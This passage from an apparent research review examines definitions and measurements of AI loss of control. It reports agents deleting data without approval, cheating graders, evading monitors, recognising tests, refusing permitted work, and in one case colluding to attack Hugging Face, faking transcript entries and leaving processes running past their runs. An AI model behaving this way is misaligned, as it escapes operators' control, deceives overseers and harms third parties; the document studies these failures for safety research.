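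The objection shows that most of these agents were not defiant, but Ying and colleagues' definition doesn't require defiance. An operator controls an agent through a whole system, which includes the software that writes the summaries. If the operator forbids a rollback and the system performs one, the operator has lost control of that action, whichever component failed. In the same way, a driver loses control of a car when its brake cable snaps.

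Missing information doesn't fully explain unauthorised effects, because an agent that doesn't know its limits can still ask before acting. In a moderation task, two of the models Ying and colleagues tested received the same summary, which omitted the earlier instruction to leave accounts alone. One model asked for approval before suspending five accounts, and the other suspended them without asking.

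Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that some agents take unauthorised actions even when reminded of their instructions. They based their experiment on a real incident in which, as Goldman (2026) reported, an agent deleted a Meta researcher's inbox despite an instruction to ask first. The agent in the experiment was told to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30. The summary produced by compaction omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8 per cent). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

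How far a missing rule excuses a violation also depends on the rule. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a ban on emails in any language but English. The increase was only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. No agent could guess the language rule, but a well-trained one should keep the social security number private without a reminder.

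So these results show operators losing control of particular actions, but they are weak evidence that agents want to escape control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. Someone who has to stop an action can therefore investigate its cause later, but someone forecasting whether more capable systems will overpower people needs to know the cause, because a better summary would fix a forgotten rule but not a hostile goal.

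### Completion, stopping and escape

A rate of 55 per cent also depends on how long the agents had, because an agent with 100 attempts has more chances to overstep than one with ten. Bouke (2026) therefore models how the risk builds up with each attempt in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*.

The model uses hazards. A hazard is the probability that something happens at a given attempt, provided that the run has not already ended. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had used hazards to study how long agents wait before claiming a reward, which is the only way a run can end early in their setting. Bouke allows several endings to compete:

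- The agent completes the task within its permissions, with hazard $s$.
- It stops safely, by reporting that it can't do the task or by asking a person, with hazard $g$.
- It escapes, meaning that it causes an effect outside its permissions, with hazard $e$.

Otherwise the run continues, even after a safeguard blocks an out-of-scope attempt. An external monitor that can end the run adds a fourth hazard. The budget, $K$, is the number of attempts allowed.

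Suppose the hazards stay constant, and let $h = s+g+e$. The run survives each attempt with probability $1-h$. To escape at attempt $t$, it has to survive $t-1$ attempts and then escape, which has probability $e(1-h)^{t-1}$. Adding this up over all attempts gives the probability of escape within the budget:

$$F_E(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

Take an agent that never stops early and is as likely to escape as to complete its task, with both hazards at 0.01. Over ten attempts,

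$$F_E(10) = \tfrac{0.01}{0.02}\left[1-0.98^{10}\right] \approx 0.0915,$$

which Bouke gives as 0.092. With both hazards at 0.10, the result is

$$F_E(10) = \tfrac{0.10}{0.20}\left[1-0.80^{10}\right] \approx 0.446.$$

The second agent escapes almost five times as often because its runs end sooner, although each agent is as likely to escape as to complete at any given attempt. After ten attempts, 82 per cent of the first agent's runs are still going, compared with 11 per cent of the second's. With unlimited attempts, both would escape half the time, since the probability approaches $e/h$. Escape rates of 9 and 45 per cent in two tests may therefore come from agents that would escape equally often in the long run.

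An operator can also work backwards from a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the highest acceptable probability of escape, to the largest budget that respects it:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With hazards of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the value before rounding is $\ln 0.9 / \ln 0.98 \approx 5.2$, so the largest safe budget is five attempts. Five attempts give a probability of 4.8 per cent and six give 5.7. If the tolerance is at least $e/h$, no budget is too large.

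Safe stopping matters most when the agent cannot complete its task within its permissions ($s=0$). If it also never stops, it will eventually escape. The table compares two such agents, both with an escape hazard of 0.01.

| Attempts allowed | Agent never stops ($g=0$) | Agent sometimes stops ($g=0.04$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |

A ten-attempt test would hardly distinguish these agents, but an operator who let them run for a hundred attempts would see a threefold difference.

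Impossible tasks may also raise the escape hazard itself. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stopped recorded runs at risky moments and asked models for the next action. Leading models chose an unsafe action in 27 to 40 per cent of cases when there was no safe way to fulfil the request, but in 5 to 7 per cent when there was one. Bouke also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for human review, its cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Flagging may have ended runs that would otherwise have led to cheating, or having the option may have made the model less inclined to cheat. The published totals are not enough to tell which.

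Constant hazards make the formulas simple, but they are often unrealistic. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the forbidden tool appeared only after the agent had done some legitimate work, so the escape hazard was zero at first and then jumped. An operator who estimated a safe budget from the early steps would be far too optimistic. Bouke's general formula lets the hazards change from one attempt to the next. With a budget of three attempts, the probability of escape is

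$$e_1 + (1-h_1)\,e_2 + (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\,e_3,$$

and each further attempt adds another term of the same kind.

The formula describes one agent. If ten agents each have a 9.15 per cent chance of escape and their escapes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is $1-(1-0.0915)^{10}$, or about 62 per cent. Agents that share a model or an environment are not independent, so the true chance could be anywhere from 9.15 to 91.5 per cent.

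### Trying and succeeding

Bouke divides the escape hazard into two parts:

$$e_t = a_t\, b_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the probability that the agent tries something outside its permissions at attempt $t$, and $b_t$ is the probability that such an attempt has an effect. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them outside its permissions, and a safeguard blocks 190 of those. Then $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.05$ and the escape hazard $e$ is 0.01. Ying and colleagues' definition gives the same score to an agent that makes only ten unauthorised attempts in 1,000, with nothing to block them, although the first agent would cause twenty times as many unauthorised effects if its safeguard failed.

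Developers can lower $a$ through training and instructions, and operators can lower $b$ by isolating the agent and limiting its permissions. Halving either one halves $e$. Bouke warns that $a$ is not strictly a property of the agent, nor $b$ of the environment, because each influences the other. A blocked agent may try harder or choose a route that is easier to get through.

In Ying and colleagues' simulation, the forbidden tool always worked once it was available, so $b=1$ and the escape hazard measures the agent's tendency alone. It is harder to estimate $b$ from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), in which agents used a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one group of tasks, Llama 3.1 tried to break the rules 82 per cent of the time in a version of the bank that blocked violations, and succeeded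 41 per cent of the time in a version that allowed them. The agent may have behaved differently in the two versions. In one example, it tried to send $2,000 at once when violations were blocked, but split the sum into two transfers when they were allowed. So the ratio of the two rates, one half, is not a reliable estimate of $b$, although Bouke treats them as $a$ and $ab$ from the same runs.

### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

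Bouke then audited the published evidence from January 2025 to September 2026 to see whether it includes the information needed to apply the model. The audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step agent evaluations.

In 20 of the 22 incidents, an agent caused an effect outside its permissions. Nineteen of the 22 happened partly because an environment meant to be isolated had open internet access. Bouke concludes that loss of control often results from persistent agents meeting permissive boundaries. However, the reports can't show how often boundaries hold, because people mostly write reports after a boundary has failed.

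Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permissions, and it is unclear from nine reports whether it could. In 13 incidents the agent carried on, and five reports contain no information about whether it stopped. One agent tried to abort, but a configuration error prevented the command from working. An observer who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that this agent had no tendency to stop.

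Bouke also recalculated figures that OpenAI had published about agents that exchanged messages without permission. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents probably spend more attempts on tasks they can't finish, so the ratio reflects longer exposure as well as any greater tendency to overstep at each attempt.

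The evaluations have more gaps than the incident reports.

| What the model needs | Evaluations that provide it, at least in part (of 102) |
|---|---|
| A record of unauthorised effects or broken specifications | 87 |
| Safe stopping scored as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts recorded separately from successful ones | 23 |
| Runs that use up their budget kept separate from failures | 20 |
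| A statement of whether the agent knows its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step records released | 26 |

No evaluation provides all the information needed. An agent that exhausts its budget of attempts might later have finished, stopped or escaped, so its run is incomplete rather than failed. Seventy-nine evaluations do not distinguish incomplete runs from failed ones, which makes it impossible to tell how many runs were still at risk at each attempt. The evaluations also use 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool use to a minute, so a hazard of 0.01 in one may have no equivalent in another.

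Bouke wrote both the model and the audit questions, so the evaluations were judged by a standard their designers had never seen. Some answers also required judgement. A second reader who checked the incident reports agreed with the first in only 55 per cent of cases on whether the task was feasible, mostly because they disagreed about whether the report contained any information about feasibility. Even so, anyone who wants to know whether an agent or its environment was at fault needs a count of blocked attempts, whether or not they use hazards.

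### Who decides what is authorised?

Both Ying and colleagues' definition and Bouke's model assume that somebody has specified the authorised set. Some room for dispute remains even in a simulation with a written policy. A separate AI model classified 5.5 per cent of Ying and colleagues' first 1,200 runs differently from their program, mostly because it counted skipped checks as loss of control.

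Everyday instructions leave far more unspecified. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task, they listed specific actions that the user had not authorised. Agents took at least one listed action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. This approach does not require a list of everything an agent is allowed to do, but it misses any unlisted overreach, so the true rate on these tasks may be higher.

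Anthropic's check on its coding agent has a stricter default. It treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. In a test on 52 real cases of excessive initiative, the check allowed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

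Qu and colleagues' definition includes actions that a request authorises only implicitly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped its limits when their prompts stated them, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when they removed only that statement. Whether those runs were loss of control depends on what a reasonable user would have taken for granted, which no formula determines.

Permission can also depend on a sequence of actions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then shares a summary with a team. Someone checking each step separately would probably approve them all, though together they may expose private data. Similarly, each payment in the split transfer in Yu and colleagues' bank was within the limit, but the policy prohibited splitting. Ying and colleagues' formula can cover such cases if the state $s_t$ includes everything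 the agent has done so far, but someone must then specify which histories make an otherwise harmless step unauthorised.

An agent that refuses every task never has an unauthorised effect, so the company using it has not lost control under Ying and colleagues' definition. Under the EU Code, however, the company may have lost the ability to direct the model reliably. This weakness in Ying and colleagues' definition matters in practice. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models often refused permitted work that merely looked risky.

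### Severity, approval and concealed aims

The definition treats deleting an advertisement and deleting a hospital database alike. Zhang and colleagues defend leaving harm out of the definition by pointing to the law, where people who act for others commit a breach if they exceed their authority, even if nothing bad happens. The AI agents they tested overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9 per cent) as when it would not (20.8 per cent), and a test for harm alone would have missed 37 per cent of the overreach they observed. This is a good reason to record harmless violations, but not to use the number of violations as a measure of danger, since Stix and colleagues would class nearly all of them as deviations.

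One remedy is to score severity separately from authorisation. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model used two scales to grade sessions that a safety system had flagged. One scale measured how much harm an action did, and the other measured how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of sessions where an automated check made the decisions.

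The second scale is useful because people also authorise harmful acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one routine request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, a command that the operator approves belongs to the authorised set, so the other 86 per cent of cases would involve no loss of control. Yet people who approve whatever they see are a clear example of passive loss of control. An agent could even stay within the authorised set by misleading its operator into giving permission. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition would rule this out if a well-informed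 operator would have asked for shutdown.

An agent with a concealed aim is even harder to detect. It might do only authorised work for months because it expects more access later. Ying and colleagues' definition would not apply until the agent caused an unauthorised effect, and Bouke's model would record a series of successful completions. For this reason, Uuk and colleagues assess strategic deception and self-preservation, which could lead to loss of control, before any unauthorised effect occurs. Ying and colleagues deliberately exclude intentions so that the label depends on records anyone can check. This is a reasonable trade-off when investigating an incident, because the effect has already happened. But a clean record under this definition supports giving an agent more access only if the agent had real opportunities to exceed its authority and no reason to wait for better ones.

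## Whether behavioural tests measure loss of control

Most evaluators test AI systems for properties that they expect to lead to a loss of control, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist shutdown, and treat a positive result as a warning. Doctors similarly measure cholesterol to estimate the risk of a heart attack, but they can rely on decades of records of which patients fell ill. No such records exist for AI systems that permanently escape human control.

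The link between a property and loss of control therefore has to come from theory. Uuk and colleagues take it from threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. In one, an AI system that understands it is in training behaves well to win people's trust, then seizes power after they deploy it. Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from such accounts and treat them as necessary contributors to loss of control, but acknowledge that nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

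If a property is necessary for loss of control, good evidence that AI systems lack it would count strongly against that outcome, but evidence that they have it would establish much less. It is debatable whether all eight properties are necessary. For example, a system that can copy itself to servers beyond its developer's reach may not need to be able to persuade people.

### Three kinds of validity

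Uuk and colleagues judge tests by three kinds of validity, which they take from a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues.

Construct validity means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found models cheating in all of its capability evaluations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have a capability because it completed a difficult task, when it actually exploited a flaw in the task or its environment.

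Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of a property. Researchers have tested self-preservation by putting models in scenarios where someone is about to shut them down. Uuk and colleagues point out that these tests omit quieter forms of self-preservation, such as hiding a capability or gathering resources long before any threat appears.

External validity is the degree to which results hold outside the test. In a randomised trial of persuasion, models did better than the comparison group at changing people's minds. But the participants were similar to one another and the conditions were tightly controlled, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

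Salaudeen and colleagues also describe criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted standard, as when cholesterol readings match later heart attacks. Uuk and colleagues leave it out because no accepted standard exists for these properties.

### How Uuk and colleagues scored the evidence

They assessed 19 studies. Some studies cover several properties, which gives 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the authors independently scored each pair on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. Counting up their published scores gives this distribution:

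| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

A fixed rule turns the three scores into a label. A single "insufficient" score makes the evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores make the property highly plausible if the study supports it, or highly implausible if the study counts against it. Anything else is weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Only one of the 25 pairs received a "highly" label. In that study, models failed tests of situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances). The pair scored "caution" for external validity, so even a "highly" label doesn't guarantee that a result holds in real use.

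A second rule combines the studies of each property. A weak label applies if most of the evidence supports it, and a property with roughly equal weak evidence on both sides is labelled speculative. A "highly" label requires at least one such study and no weak or strong evidence against it. Uuk and colleagues also estimated what stricter and more lenient raters would have concluded.

| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
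|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
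| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, and its "weakly plausible" rating is the only one at that level that holds under stricter scoring. However, most of the studies gave the models strong hints or explicit goals. They show that models can deceive people when the set-up encourages it, but not that training produces models that would do so unprompted.

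The three raters agreed unanimously on 60 per cent of the 75 scores. Any two of them agreed 72.9 per cent of the time on average, but since 79 per cent of all individual scores were "caution", they would have agreed 64.2 per cent of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore low:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.729-0.642}{1-0.642} \approx 0.24.$$

Another measure, designed for such lopsided scores, gives 0.67. Almost all disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The raters may have seen AI-written critiques of the studies before scoring, which could have made their scores more similar.

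### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. In one study of reward hacking, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Uuk and colleagues give this finding the same label as studies of much more frequent behaviour. They would label the evidence for a dangerous property "speculative" if nobody had studied it well, however common the property was.

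The overall label is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the properties are necessary. If loss of control required all eight, it could be no more plausible than the least plausible of them, which is situational awareness at "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues instead report the strongest verdict that any property reached. They explain that they are summarising the evidence, not calculating a combined estimate, but a reader who sees only the headline could miss this.

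The verdicts are old for this field. The paper dates from October 2026 but covers only models released up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025. They describe the result as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

### Yampolskiy's four types of control

The result also depends on how Uuk and colleagues define control. They adopt a 2020 account by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguishes four types of control. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, "Clear my afternoon."

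| Type of control | How the system treats instructions | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Follows them literally | Deletes every entry, including a hospital appointment |
| Implicit | Applies common sense | Cancels the meetings but keeps the hospital appointment |
| Intention-based (Yampolskiy calls it "aligned") | Works out what the person wants | Sees that a report is due tomorrow, moves the meetings and silences calls |
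| Delegated | Acts on what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for instructions | Had already cleared the afternoon before the manager asked |

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe, because literal obedience can do damage, and sometimes impossible, because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey me". Yampolskiy also considers full delegation a loss of control, since the system then pursues its own goals. Between these extremes, giving a system more freedom to interpret requests prevents some accidents but makes its behaviour harder to predict.

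Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, and exclude explicit and delegated control. They assess only active loss of control that no human intended, and within that only power-seeking, in which a system gathers resources and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They chose power-seeking because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable.

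That is a sensible research priority, but it limits what their verdict covers. They do not assess systems that are unpredictable but do not seek power, although such systems can meet their definition. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, some agents overstepped their permissions after losing track of them. The operators had failed to steer these agents, but the verdict would not reflect that. The assessment also omits passive loss of control, because assessing it would have required studies of people. "Weakly plausible" is therefore a judgement about the evidence for one route to loss of control. The EU Code's wording concerns whether people can reliably direct a model, and the evidence that they sometimes cannot is much stronger.

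### When a system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a problem for every behavioural definition because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, when testing Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, a tester can set the request to "shut down", but cannot so easily control whether the system believes the request is real. The system might therefore obey in every trial and still refuse once deployed.

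UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) contains a striking figure. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose that an agent oversteps its permissions in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the tester will record a rate of

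$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 20\% \approx 1.8\%.$$

If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of its real tasks, the rate in use will be

$$0.10 \times 1\% + 0.90 \times 20\% \approx 18\%.$$

The test would understate the problem tenfold. But if the agent were just as suspicious during real tasks, the two rates would be equal. So the 96 per cent figure alone doesn't show that test results are misleading. One also needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use and how much that changes its behaviour.

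cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second quantity evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, they connected such awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

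*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Two Anthropic models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Even so, the size of Fable 5.2's drop makes Uuk and colleagues' "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness look out of date.

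Good results are particularly hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. UK AISI found that two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Awareness can also make results look worse, because a model that believes the scenario isn't real may do things it would otherwise avoid.

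One response is to look inside the model rather than rely on its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for this because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and similar threats. Another is to read the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. A model capable of this could also recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it.

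Evaluation awareness matters less for classifying past events, because Ying and colleagues' definition applies whatever the agent believed.

### How far real incidents help

Real incidents may seem to have the external validity that tests lack. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. Nobody can dismiss them as artefacts of a simulation, because their targets were real.

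However, the incident took place inside an evaluation, with internet access switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the rate of nine in 43 applies to that setup and not to ordinary use. The problem of awareness also remained, even though the targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This is sound advice, because a model that can reason its way to treating real people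 as simulated is dangerous whether or not that reasoning is sincere.

Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement.

Testers also can't keep making their tests more realistic. UK AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access among the changes it made before resuming. Uuk and colleagues anticipated this limit, arguing that responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence with high external validity for the most dangerous properties,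 so the lack of such evidence would not show that the danger is absent.

Incidents in ordinary use avoid some of these problems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites an observatory that has documented hundreds of them from publicly shared conversations, including apparent scheming and deception. These are good evidence that the indicators occur outside laboratories. But as of June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control, so the records could not show how often an indicator leads to one. Many of the same incidents might already count as loss of control under Ying and colleagues' definition, which a single unauthorised effect satisfies.

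Continuous monitoring of deployed systems would give a fuller picture than scattered reports, but monitors also miss things. UK AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Because UK AISI asked for the escapes, these figures measure the model's ability to evade a monitor rather than its inclination to.

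Bollinger and colleagues point out that detecting passive loss of control means monitoring how people respond to an agent. Even a perfect record of what AI systems do would therefore not be enough. An investigator could also measure how often people reject the agent's proposals, or whether they notice mistakes planted in its work.

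## Four cases judged by each definition

People who accept all the reported facts about an event can still disagree about whether anyone lost control. Three real events and one hypothetical show where the definitions lead to different conclusions, and how those differences affect companies that have to decide what to report.

### What the agents did

In the first case, from July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and its user later reversed the deletion.

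In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing or using internally had, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the organisations affected, but a State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that one model had filed a visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. According to Hoefer (*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

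The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what followed.

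About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to trick the program that scored their work. On July 11 this effort turned into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. They included more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

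The agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so answers the agents had worked out days earlier would have passed. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help their "peers".

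About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13.

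METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. Their agreement with the company excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. Each of these gaps affects at least one verdict.

In the fourth case, which is hypothetical, a government agency pays out $10 billion a year in disability benefits. At first it lets an AI system draft decisions, later it lets the system issue them, and eventually it lets the system hear the appeals. Over ten years the caseworkers who could judge a claim retire, and the agency doesn't replace them. The system has followed every instruction and would stop as soon as anyone asked. But nobody left at the agency can tell whether its decisions are right, and if it stopped, claimants would go unpaid for months.

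### The verdicts

The EU Code has two rows in the table because the "or" in its definition can be read in two ways. "Too thin" means the public record does not contain enough information to settle the question.

| Definition | Deleted database | Visa applications | Hugging Face | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 chapter | No | No | No | Depends on the meaning of "control" |
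| EU Code, if losing one ability is enough | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "direct" |
| EU Code, if people must lose all three | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53, loss-of-control clause | No | No | No | Only if someone is hurt, and perhaps not then |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Deviation | Deviation at most | Probably deviation, but the cost is unclear | Bounded, if errors cost over $1.4 billion |
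| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Too thin | Too thin | Too thin | Lost, because caution fails |
| Setting and reaching goals (Chin and colleagues) | Lost briefly, by the user | Barely lost, by Anthropic | Lost for days, by both companies | Lost |
| Unauthorised effect (Ying and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Safety Report's definition excludes the attack by 700 agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI could end the agents' runs and Hugging Face could shut them out, so regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. The agents worked for days before anyone stopped them, but this doesn't change the verdict, because the report's glossary defines control as an ability, which people can have without using it. Under the EU Code, the attack counts as loss of control if losing one ability is enough, since OpenAI plainly failed to direct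 these agents reliably. People can accept all of METR's findings and still disagree about whether this was loss of control, because they define the term differently.

New facts could still change the verdict under the Safety Report's definition. OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its systems after July 13, a period METR did not investigate. If the agents had become able to prevent OpenAI from ending their runs, regaining control would have been much harder. Nothing in METR's report suggests that they could.

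Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, the break-in probably belongs to the same class as a deleted database that one man restored. The classification is uncertain partly because METR did not assess the damage. But even an exact figure would not settle much, because the threshold would put losses of $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion in different classes.

### Why the shutdown test gives no answer

Carey and Everitt's obedience condition remains undecided in all three real cases. On the public record, nobody asked the Replit agent or the visa model to shut down while it was acting. A freeze on changes differs from a shutdown request because it restricts what an agent may do while it keeps running.

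In the Hugging Face case, nobody has explained publicly why so many agents stopped together on July 12, so it's unclear whether a person ordered it. Stopping an agent did not always stop what it had started, because some agents left behind small programs that sent information to the message board after their runs had ended. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Since Carey and Everitt's model counts subagents, ending the coordinator's run alone would not have been enough.

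Vigilance depends on what OpenAI's staff could see at the time and whether that should have led them to stop the test. METR's agreement did not cover that either. Most of the uncertainty here comes from missing facts rather than the lack of a shared definition, and a log of who saw what, who ordered a stop and which processes continued would resolve it.

### Whose control, and from what moment

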